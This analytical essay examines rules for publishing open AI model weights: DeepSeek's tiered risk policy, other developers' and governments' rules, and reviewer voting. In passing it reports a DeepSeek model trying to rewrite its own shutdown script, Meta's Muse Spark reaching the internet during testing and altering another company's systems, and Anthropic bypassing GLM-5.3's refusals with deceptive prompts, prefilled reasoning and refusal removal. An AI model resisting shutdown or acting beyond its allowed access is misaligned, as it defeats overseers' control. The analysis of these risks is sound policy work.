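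On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, the dangers that very capable models could pose to society as a whole. By the next day the company had removed the document from its website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the policy is in force as published, but users had saved copies, and the press accounts agree on the main provisions.

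Even a summary was unusual for a Chinese company. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for such risks internally and that Chinese companies did not announce their findings. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reported that an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

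DeepSeek grades a model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. In each area it compares the model with the best open model and with the leading closed models. As *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, the result puts the model at one of three levels:

| Level | Ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
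|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

A red line is the point beyond which DeepSeek considers a risk unacceptable. The company takes its five kinds of red line from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each depends on where people run the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the weights in stages, according to IT之家.

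According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, testers address three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the intended channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is merely able to deceive people from one that also tends to do so.

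That distinction is more useful for hosted models than for open ones. Someone who downloads a model can train it to do what it tended not to do, so only the first question helps much against deliberate misuse. The second still matters for accidents, since most people who run an open model won't retrain it.

### Which error each clause prevents

Several clauses make wrongful releases less likely. DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so a model that is safe behind the company's filters doesn't automatically become available for download. The comparison by area identifies a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking. DeepSeek also keeps the people who test a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release.

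Before publishing any model, the company tests it without the filters of its own service. These filters can hide how often a model misbehaves. In an assessment that Concordia AI published a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters and in 40% without them.

However, removing the service's filters does not remove the model's own refusals, and those refusals made the published gpt-oss look harmless in biology. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention malicious fine-tuning as part of its testing. If the company leaves it out, its tests miss the version of the model that a capable attacker would use.

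Other clauses protect against wrongful withholding. Models at L1 need no committee approval. For stronger models, DeepSeek weighs possible misuse against the benefits to defenders, who can run an open model on their own machines. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It can still offer the original through its website if that channel passes a separate review.

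The default changes with the level. DeepSeek publishes an L1 model after a standard assessment and withholds the weights of an L3 model unless it can document a margin. At L2, the committee decides how to interpret unclear evidence. The accounts include no deadline at any level, so an L3 model could wait indefinitely for an analysis that nobody is required to finish.

The company must also use its judgement to choose the comparison models and tests, and to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. It sets no numerical limits, and says that its red lines rest mainly on expert opinion and on an international discussion that is only beginning. The experts may well be right about where the danger starts, but without a number, "a sufficient margin" from a red line can mean almost anything, and a company that wants to publish a model can interpret it to allow the release.

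Outsiders will have little to check this against, because DeepSeek documents the margin internally and does not promise to publish the full analysis. It does promise to release a model card with each model, stating what risks it evaluated and why it published the weights. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek commissioned the assessment by Concordia AI, so it has let outsiders test a model at least once. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

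### Two models that the levels would misjudge

Even if DeepSeek applied its levels honestly, it could make either error.

The first hypothetical model is as persuasive as the best closed models but adds almost nothing to what propagandists can do, because they already get equally persuasive text from hosted models, where it is rarely detected as propaganda. Publishing the weights would help thousands of small companies and do little harm. DeepSeek would still put the model at L3, because the model matches the leading closed models in harmful manipulation.

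The company would then have to document a safety margin. No accepted method converts a score on a persuasion test into a probability of large-scale manipulation, so the testers might be unable to show any margin, even though a large one exists. The weights would then stay private. In the running example, this wrongful withholding is a loss of 5 units, or 2 if DeepSeek hosts the model. The red-line analysis lets the committee consider what attackers can already do, which could prevent the mistake, but the L3 rule requires it to withhold the weights whenever that analysis is inconclusive.

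The second model answers 60 of 100 questions about dangerous biology correctly, and the best open model answers 62. DeepSeek would put the second model at L1. But it runs on a gaming computer, while the best open model needs a cluster of specialised processors. Many people who could never have used the best open model can use this one, including some who want to do harm. Releasing it is dangerous and would cause a loss of 100 units.

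DeepSeek might still notice, since it tests L1 models too, and it has committed not to publish a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But for L1 models it requires neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval, and when it compares test scores it doesn't consider how easily people can run the model.

The two-point difference in scores could also easily be due to chance, since a score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. A new model exactly as capable as the best open one would score below it about half the time, and DeepSeek would then treat the new model as L1 instead of L2. Weak elicitation would also place a new model too low.

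DeepSeek could reduce both problems fairly easily. It could treat any model within, say, 10 points of the best open one as L2, and move a model up a level if it runs on much cheaper hardware than the model it is compared with. For L3, it could set a date for the red-line analysis and accept, instead of a margin, evidence that a release adds nothing to attackers' abilities. The extra L2 reviews would delay some harmless models, but at a loss ratio of 20, it is worth wrongly withholding up to 20 models to prevent one wrongful release.

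Another weakness is harder to fix. The red lines are absolute limits, but DeepSeek uses relative levels to decide whether to check a model against them. If a rival publishes a model that crosses a red line, every slightly weaker model falls into L1. This may be reasonable for deliberate misuse, but not for accidents such as loss of control, because each additional model makes these accidents more likely.

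The policy avoids a mistake that can come from comparing a model only with closed ones. An open model with a dangerous skill that no other open model has is always at L2 or above, even if closed models are far ahead, so DeepSeek has to analyse it. The width of L2 depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If open models catch up completely in some area, L2 disappears there, and a small improvement could move a model from L1 straight to L3.

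### Rules at other developers

OpenAI tested gpt-oss more aggressively than DeepSeek's policy seems to require, but its decision depended just as much on comparison with other models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. They call this standard a moving target, set inside the company without external oversight. The claim about oversight is slightly too harsh, because three outside reviewers examined the method, though none had a say in the release.

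OpenAI's decision covered one model, but DeepSeek's policy is a standing rule, so others can check it for mistakes by applying it to models that don't exist yet, like the two imagined above.

Meta also has a written framework, based on marginal risk. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment under that framework, which doesn't require it to publish one. The French developer Mistral had only a system for moderating users' inputs and no further capability tests. Both descriptions date from July 2025, and either company may have changed its practice since.

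| Developer or proposal | Comparison | Tests | Reason to withhold the weights | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Best open and leading closed models, by area | Without service filters | No committee approval (L2) or no documented margin (L3) | Committee decides at L2, withhold at L3 |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss, August 2025 | Open models, o3 and its own "High" threshold | Malicious fine-tuning in biology and hacking | Model reaches High or adds substantially to existing danger | Company's judgement |
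| Meta, July 2025 | What could happen without the model | No public assessment of Llama 4 | Model makes a catastrophe possible | Company's judgement |
| Mistral, July 2025 | None documented | Moderation of inputs only | None documented | Company's judgement |
| Özcan and colleagues | Shared thresholds, still to be set | Specific threat scenarios | No credible evidence that the risks are manageable | Withhold or restrict access |

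None of the five has a documented deadline for deciding. Only DeepSeek and the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* have a stated default for unclear evidence, and both favour withholding the weights of the most capable models.

Differences between companies' release rules matter because attackers can choose the most permissive developer. In 2025 Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability. Özcan and colleagues see this as evidence of inconsistent standards, but acknowledge that the index doesn't measure the weapons risks that worried Anthropic. R1 could have scored higher on the index and still been much worse at biology, which can't be determined without comparable tests from both companies.

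### The tiers of *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and colleagues propose a common scheme in which a model becomes more open as the evidence of its safety grows. Most models would stay open to everyone. Frontier models that exceed defined safety thresholds but have clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that prevents them from copying the weights. Some models might never become safe enough for any of these tiers.

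Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could then present a *safety case*, a structured argument that connects precise claims about a model's safety to the evidence for them. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must not publish the weights unless it can show that the release is safe.

The scheme offers more channels than DeepSeek's policy and would stop a developer from choosing its own red lines. But it has no numbered tiers or thresholds, so a developer with a finished model can't yet use it to reach a decision. The comparison with medical data is also imperfect. A leak from a medical database harms the people whose records it holds, but if a single verified researcher leaks a model's weights, restricted access becomes a full release. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox is therefore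 safer than a download, however carefully the developer checks the recipients.

The strict burden of proof could also lead developers to withhold many harmless models. If a developer had to prove safety in the unclear cases above, it would keep 270 harmless models private to avoid releasing 30 dangerous ones. That would be justified at a loss ratio of 20 but not at 5. The restricted tiers make the requirement more tolerable, because the researchers who most need a model can still get access when it fails the test for open release.

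### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act relaxes some requirements for open models. A company that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers must give regulators and business customers. The company still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

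The company loses this exemption if the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training has taken more than 10^25 calculations, which only very large training runs reach. The company must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Training compute is easy to verify, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a release would be. A small model trained on a large model's answers can fall below the limit and still have a dangerous skill.

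Providers of models with systemic risk can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The drafters acknowledged that nobody can properly monitor an open model after release, so the code emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, which would require it to do more than moderate inputs if its models pose a systemic risk.

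The code also relies on comparison with open models. In an example framework based on it, METR (2025) drops the duty to protect unreleased weights when a model is inferior to an open model already on the market. The reasoning is similar to that of DeepSeek's L1, and it has the same weakness if the better open model is too expensive for most attackers to run.

The Act doesn't set a probability of danger above which a company must withhold weights. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. This works for a hosted service, but it can't retrieve copies people have downloaded. A European company that builds on DeepSeek's weights may also need to run its own tests for high-risk uses, since it can't see DeepSeek's analysis of the margin.

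In the United States, NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that had introduced safety standards and reporting duties for developers of advanced models. The US standards agency's voluntary guidelines remained, but Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal rule specifically on open weights as of July 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that month, encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to publish weights.

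The government can intervene without such a rule, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic had no published threshold it could use to predict that decision.

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China had not barred the publication of weights by August 2026, although its government could do so. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. One regulation commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", which leaves officials free to favour either one. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee updated its AI safety framework, warning for the first time that the most powerful models might get around safeguards and resist being shut down. The draft export list of October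 is closer to a release threshold, because it would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

Webster expects Beijing to restrict open releases only if it sees security risks that outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits and that it can't reduce in other ways. Proof that a model can help make a pathogen might persuade it, as might a Mythos-like model that put critical Chinese systems at risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would persuade it, because the government already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people. Even after a serious incident, officials could filter training data or require better refusals and still leave the weights open.

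The fact that Chinese models trail the leading American ones is also a weak reason for Beijing to wait. Officials may expect any new danger to appear first in the United States, but they will get a warning only if the American developer notices the danger and makes it public. They will get no warning about an ability that first appears in a Chinese model, and a warning won't help with weights already on the internet.

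## Deciding who decides

A written rule still leaves some decisions to people. In DeepSeek's policy, for example, an ethics committee decides what happens to an L2 model when the evidence is unclear. Even if the tests stay the same, how often each kind of error occurs depends on how many people have to agree and what they stand to gain.

### How many approvals to require

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of screening projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher one approve it. In a *polyarchy*, two firms judge projects separately, and a project goes ahead if either accepts it. If the reviewers are equally accurate in both, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. For model weights, requiring every reviewer's consent therefore leads to fewer wrongful releases but more wrongful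 withholdings than letting any one reviewer approve.

In the running example, the test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of harmless ones. Suppose that each reviewer is as accurate as this test and that their errors are independent. Among 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, different rules give these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models published | Harmless models withheld | Expected cost per model |
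|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10 | 180 | 1.90 |
| Two reviewers, withhold if either objects | 1 | 324 | 1.72 |
| Two reviewers, withhold only if both object | 19 | 36 | 2.08 |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 3 | 94 | 0.75 |

A developer with two reviewers can require both to approve a release or let either one approve it. These rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, which happens with 18 dangerous models and 288 harmless ones. Publishing all of these would cause 1,800 units of harm and withholding them would cause 1,440, so the developer should require both reviewers to approve. If a wrongful release were less than 16 times as bad as a wrongful withholding, the developer should let either reviewer approve.

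Calling in a third reviewer to settle disagreements is much better than either rule, and the developer would need the third reviewer for only 306 of the 1,000 models. But if all three had to approve a release, the expected cost would be 2.21, which is worse than with a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) found in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that the best number of required approvals rises with the size of the committee, but more slowly. A developer that requires another approval every time something goes wrong will end up withholding too many models.

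Reviewers may also behave differently when they know that someone else will check the model. In the 1985 paper, reviewers whose approval is final set a stricter standard than reviewers in a hierarchy, which can change how the two arrangements compare. Reviewers may also become careless. If each of two reviewers relies on the other and catches only 80% of dangerous models instead of 90%, requiring both to consent results in a loss of 2.02, which is higher than the loss with one careful reviewer.

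### Reviewers with the same blind spots

These figures are based on the assumption that the two reviewers' errors are independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this assumption using 28 language models as reviewers. The models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items with known answers in fact checking, mathematics, code review and common misconceptions. Li and Hai measured how closely the errors matched, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The average was about 0.6 for open models from different families. The median for repeated runs of the same model was 1.00, so asking one model three times and taking the majority view gained almost nothing.

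In the running example, if the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.6 and either of two reviewers could block a release, the number of dangerous models published would rise from 1 to about 4, because the second reviewer would often miss what the first one missed. The number of harmless models withheld would fall from 324 to about 271, because the mistaken objections would overlap too. The expected loss would hardly change, rising from 1.72 to 1.74. With a majority vote of three reviewers, it would double from 0.75 to 1.50.

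Requiring two reviewers to consent to a release can work less well if both use the same benchmarks. If a benchmark leaves out a method of attack, both reviewers will tend to miss models capable of it, but they may still object to different harmless models. When their errors have a correlation of 0.6 for dangerous models and zero for harmless ones, requiring both to consent gives an expected loss of 2.01, which is higher than with one reviewer. A second reviewer who fine-tunes the model or runs a laboratory trial with novices is therefore more useful than one who repeats the first reviewer's questions.

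Nobody has measured these correlations for people who review model releases, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Li and Hai also found that about 82% of the improvement over simple majority voting came from setting the number of required approvals to suit how serious each kind of error is, and the rest came from allowing for correlation. A developer that can't estimate how correlated its reviewers' errors are can still set the number of approvals this way.

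### Five developers with similar models

A careful committee controls only its own company's weights. If five developers hold similar models and each decides alone, together they form a polyarchy, because attackers need only one of them to publish. Suppose the models are dangerous to release and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. If N is the number of developers and p is each one's chance of error:

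chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For five developers this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For ten it is 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It can occur even when everyone cares only about the common good and their estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic person determines what happens. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many other people could have brought rabbits but had not.

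Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse. At a correlation of 0.6, the chance that at least one of the five developers publishes falls to about 27%, and it would be 10% if all five always made the same mistake. Shared benchmarks correlate developers' errors, so they make a committee less useful but also make it less likely that one developer will publish when the others would not.

The curse also works in reverse, when several parties can each block something. If five bodies hold a veto over the release of a harmless model and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. At the running example's 20% error rate, the chance is 67%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

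### Ways to lift the curse

The paper proposes a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides. Sharing may be difficult for AI developers, who don't always know who else has a similar model and may not want to circulate test results on how to make a pathogen. People can also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

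A developer can instead correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Publishing makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so the developer should ask how dangerous the model would be if they had all judged it dangerous. In the running example, a clean test leaves a 1.4% chance of danger. If four rivals independently tested equivalent models and all four tests flagged danger, the chance rises to 85%. But rivals may also keep their weights private because they earn more that way, in which case their decision is little evidence of danger. The developer would have to know their test results, or at least their reasons for holding back.

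The last remedy is to defer to the group in action while continuing to disagree in thought. The five developers might hold a vote, or each might publish only if it believes that most of the others would agree. With the running example's error rates of 10% for dangerous models and 20% for harmless ones, and independent errors, the results would be:

| Rule among five developers | Chance that dangerous weights come out | Chance that harmless weights stay private |
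|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 67% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Scientists have managed something like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

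Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. A vote among those able to act is easy to organise, but it excludes people who never built the means to carry out the project because they thought it a bad idea, as well as the millions of people the decision may affect. Deferring to national law has a different weakness, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. If either the United States or China banned publishing a model, developers in the other country would still be free to publish an equivalent one.

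### Objections to deferring to a group

Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied the majority. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have been useful in the past because other pressures held people back too much.

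The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* responds that those pressures still exist. People still conform by habit, and dissenters still lose money and promotions, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. The essay argues that opponents of an action should point to specific harms. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but describes well-meaning individuals as a minor factor there. A reader of the essay adds that a majority's agreement may mean little if all its members took their opinion from the same person. Shared benchmarks create the same problem for release decisions. The reader proposes that people form their views independently and combine them before anyone acts.

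Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to find dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to involve all three. Model weights fit this exception well, since no later testing stands between publication and use. The case for deferring is therefore strong for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but weak for one whose misuse would do little damage, because five cautious companies could deprive everyone of a useful tool.

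### What each developer stands to gain

The curse arises even among developers who want only the common good, and real developers also have shareholders. Commey points out that hosted access protects a company's subscription revenue, its data on how people use the model, and its customers' dependence on it. The company keeps these gains even if withholding the weights delays no attacker. Publishing the weights can also benefit a company, by making its model the standard that others build on or by pushing down the price of a rival's product. A cloud company can profit either way, by renting out computers for both hosted and open models.

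Such interests can change the release threshold substantially. Suppose a developer would bear only 10% of the harm from a wrongful release but all of the loss from a wrongful withholding. It would then compare losses of 10 and 5 instead of 100 and 5, which raises its threshold from 4.8% to 33%. Since the prior probability of danger is 10%, it would publish the weights without testing. A developer that bears all of the harm but only 10% of the loss to users has a threshold of 0.5%, so it would withhold the weights even after a clean test that leaves a 1.4% chance of danger. The bias comes from the difference between the two shares. If a developer bears 10% of both losses, the loss ratio stays at 20 and it makes the right choice for society.

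Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. David Sacks and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Amodei raised the concern that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. That concern is sound even if Anthropic benefits from it, and Sacks could still be right about the effect of the rules. Companies' positions also do not simply follow their business models, since OpenAI had signed the industry letter in favour of open weights by 2 August.

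### Outside evaluators

An evaluator that earns nothing from either choice could correct both biases. The think tank Third Way wants a mandatory, independent evaluation of every frontier model before its public release in the United States, with further checks afterwards. Such an evaluation would help most if the evaluator could stop a release and had enough staff to finish on time.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found both conditions missing from a proposed US framework. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and developers could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry.

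A deadline protects against models being wrongly withheld through delay, but it also lets developers publish untested models when the evaluator is slow. In the running example, the expected loss is 1.9 for a tested model and 10 for an untested model that the developer publishes. If developers followed the evaluator's findings and published every model it failed to review on time, the evaluator would have to finish at least 68% of its reviews on time to match or beat withholding every model, which has an expected loss of 4.5. For open weights, it would be safer to let the developer host the model once the deadline passes but keep the weights private until the review is complete.

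Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August 2026 that the White House had finished a voluntary review framework, did not plan to publish it, and had apparently left out open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the same tests should apply to open and closed models. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If that version is exempt, it would get less scrutiny than a closed model, even though Meta can't recall the weights after publishing them.

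### Liability

If courts made developers pay for the harm their models cause, developers would bear more of the cost of a wrongful release. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for the framework's other duties and as the hardest part to define.

Liability works poorly for the largest losses, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the earlier set of 1,000 wrongful releases, the average loss was about $5.1 billion, nearly all of it from one catastrophe of $5 trillion. A company worth $10 billion could pay at most $10 billion for that catastrophe, so its average payment per release would be about $105 million, or 2% of the average loss. Requiring insurance would raise that share, but no insurer could cover $5 trillion. A victim would also have to prove which model the attacker used.

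Liability also discourages only one of the two errors, releasing a model that should have been withheld. Nobody can sue a developer for not publishing a model, and the developer of a free model may earn nothing from its benefits. Strict liability could therefore lead developers to withhold too many models whose likely harms are small and easy to trace, while barely affecting decisions about models that might cause a catastrophe.

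### Antitrust protection in exchange for releases

Developers that wanted to share test results or vote on releases would face legal risk under competition law. An agreement among five rivals to keep their weights private could be a sensible precaution or a cartel that protects their subscription revenue. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain from cooperating but each expects to gain more by acting alone. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. An article in Lawfare proposes a *safe harbour*, a legal provision that would protect responsible cooperation of this kind.

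The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, would make that protection conditional. Laboratories that claimed the safe harbour could cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models, but they would have to commit to publishing capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once those versions passed independent risk evaluations. The institute's main concern is competition with China. It cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open models had 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, and it blames this partly on irregular American releases.

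The exchange addresses a company's biases in both directions. The schedule prevents it from keeping weights private indefinitely for revenue, and the evaluation prevents it from publishing a dangerous model to gain users. Cooperation would also let laboratories compare evidence before any of them acted. But if they all used the same tests, they would be more likely to make the same errors, such as missing the same danger.

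Much would depend on what happens when a model fails its evaluation. A laboratory that lost its antitrust protection would have a strong reason to press the evaluator for a pass, while one that kept it could submit models bound to fail and never publish anything. A workable version might let the laboratory substitute a smaller or older model that passes, though that model would have to be good enough for developers to want it. The institute itself says that models must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to companies' intellectual property, and that the range that meets all three conditions may be narrow. Chinese developers would remain outside the bargain, so it could reduce the curse among American laboratories but not remove it.

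## Checking past decisions and reopening them

People deciding whether to release the next model will have lopsided evidence from earlier decisions. Investigators can count any incidents involving a published model, but they have no record of the research, repairs and savings that a withheld model would have made possible.

### Learning only from visible failures

Suppose a company starts with one of the independent reviewers from the running example and requires another approval each time a published model causes visible harm. For 1,000 models, the results are:

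| Approvals required | Dangerous models published | Harmless models withheld | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 180 | 1.90 |
| Two | 1 | 324 | 1.72 |
| Three | 0.1 | 439 | 2.21 |

The only mistakes the company can observe are the dangerous models it published, and their number falls with each additional approval it requires. Requiring a third approval is a mistake, because it prevents about one wrongful release and withholds 115 more harmless models. But the company never sees evidence that would give it a reason to drop the requirement, so it gradually withholds more models.

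This drift towards withholding depends on somebody tracing the harm to the model. That is hard with downloaded weights, so a developer may see no failures and become careless instead. A public body that would be blamed for a disaster is more likely to drift towards withholding than a company that gains users from every release.

### What a harmless outcome proves

In the running example, a developer that publishes without testing has a 90% chance of doing no harm. Publishing is still a bad decision, because its expected loss is 10, compared with 4.5 for withholding. If the developer did the same with five models, it would have a 59% chance of doing no harm with any of them, and might then mistake its luck for good judgement.

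A year in which no incident is traced to the release is also weak evidence that the release was harmless. Suppose investigators have a 30% chance of tracing an incident to a dangerous release within a year, and no chance of tracing one to a harmless release. After a year with no traced incident, the probability that the release was dangerous falls from 10% to 0.07 ÷ 0.97, or 7.2%, which is still above the release threshold of 4.8%.

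A good decision can still have a bad outcome. About 1.4% of models released after a clean result on the better test will turn out to be dangerous, even though the developer was right to release each of them. Fair reviewers therefore judge a decision by what the developer knew and could have found out, and use the outcome mainly to correct the developer's estimates.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019, but released only a version less than a tenth the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days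 after the announcement.

OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse in the meantime. When its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

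There is a good case for calling OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model a false positive. In August 2019, two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. People could therefore already get a similar model during the last two and a half months of OpenAI's delay. No known wave of misuse followed either release.

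The delay probably did little harm, because it was short and researchers could work with the smaller versions. OpenAI also couldn't know in February how the larger model would compare with the smaller ones. Its most useful finding was that the last increase in size added only 0.19 points of credibility, compared with 0.65 for the previous increase. It learned less from the absence of misuse, because most people had used only the smaller versions.

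In hindsight, withholding the full model was probably an error, though one that did little harm, and OpenAI had reasonable grounds for it until the students published their copy. Nobody can judge the decision more precisely, because OpenAI never published a probability of danger or an estimate of what users would lose. Its six-month review date did help, since the August review led to the next release and the withholding did not become permanent.

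### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's report

The possible error with GLM-5.3 is a wrongful release. Z.ai had let the model practise finding software flaws in controlled environments. According to Axios, the company said on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety tests while selected security partners used the model. It published them later that month. A two-week window has a 9% chance of working, based on the earlier figures of five months for a defender to deploy protection and 13 months for adversaries to find a substitute.

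On 29 September Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, because it can build complete attacks by itself and has weak safeguards. They added that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

The main evidence is a test on known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. In a second test, which required taking full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview on 6%, and the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on none,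 according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The open models' zero scores matter most for judging the release, because they suggest that GLM-5.3 added a capability attackers could not already download.

Anthropic also tried to get around the model's refusals. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model complied 64% of the time when given a deceptive prompt, 92% of the time when the start of its reasoning was written for it, and every time once its refusals were removed. Removing them cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing on its first attempt. These tests measured the model's willingness to help and did not run any code, so they don't show that the attacks would have succeeded. They also add little to the case against publishing, since users can remove the refusals from any open model.

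### The replies

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. Tom's Hardware reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had released two new models days after its chief executive called for a slower pace. In *a year to fix security* on jyn.dev, a software developer acknowledged the financial motive but thought Anthropic was right in this case.

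Others have since tested the model, so Anthropic is no longer the only source of evidence about its abilities. CAISI called it the most capable open model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, a record for an open model.

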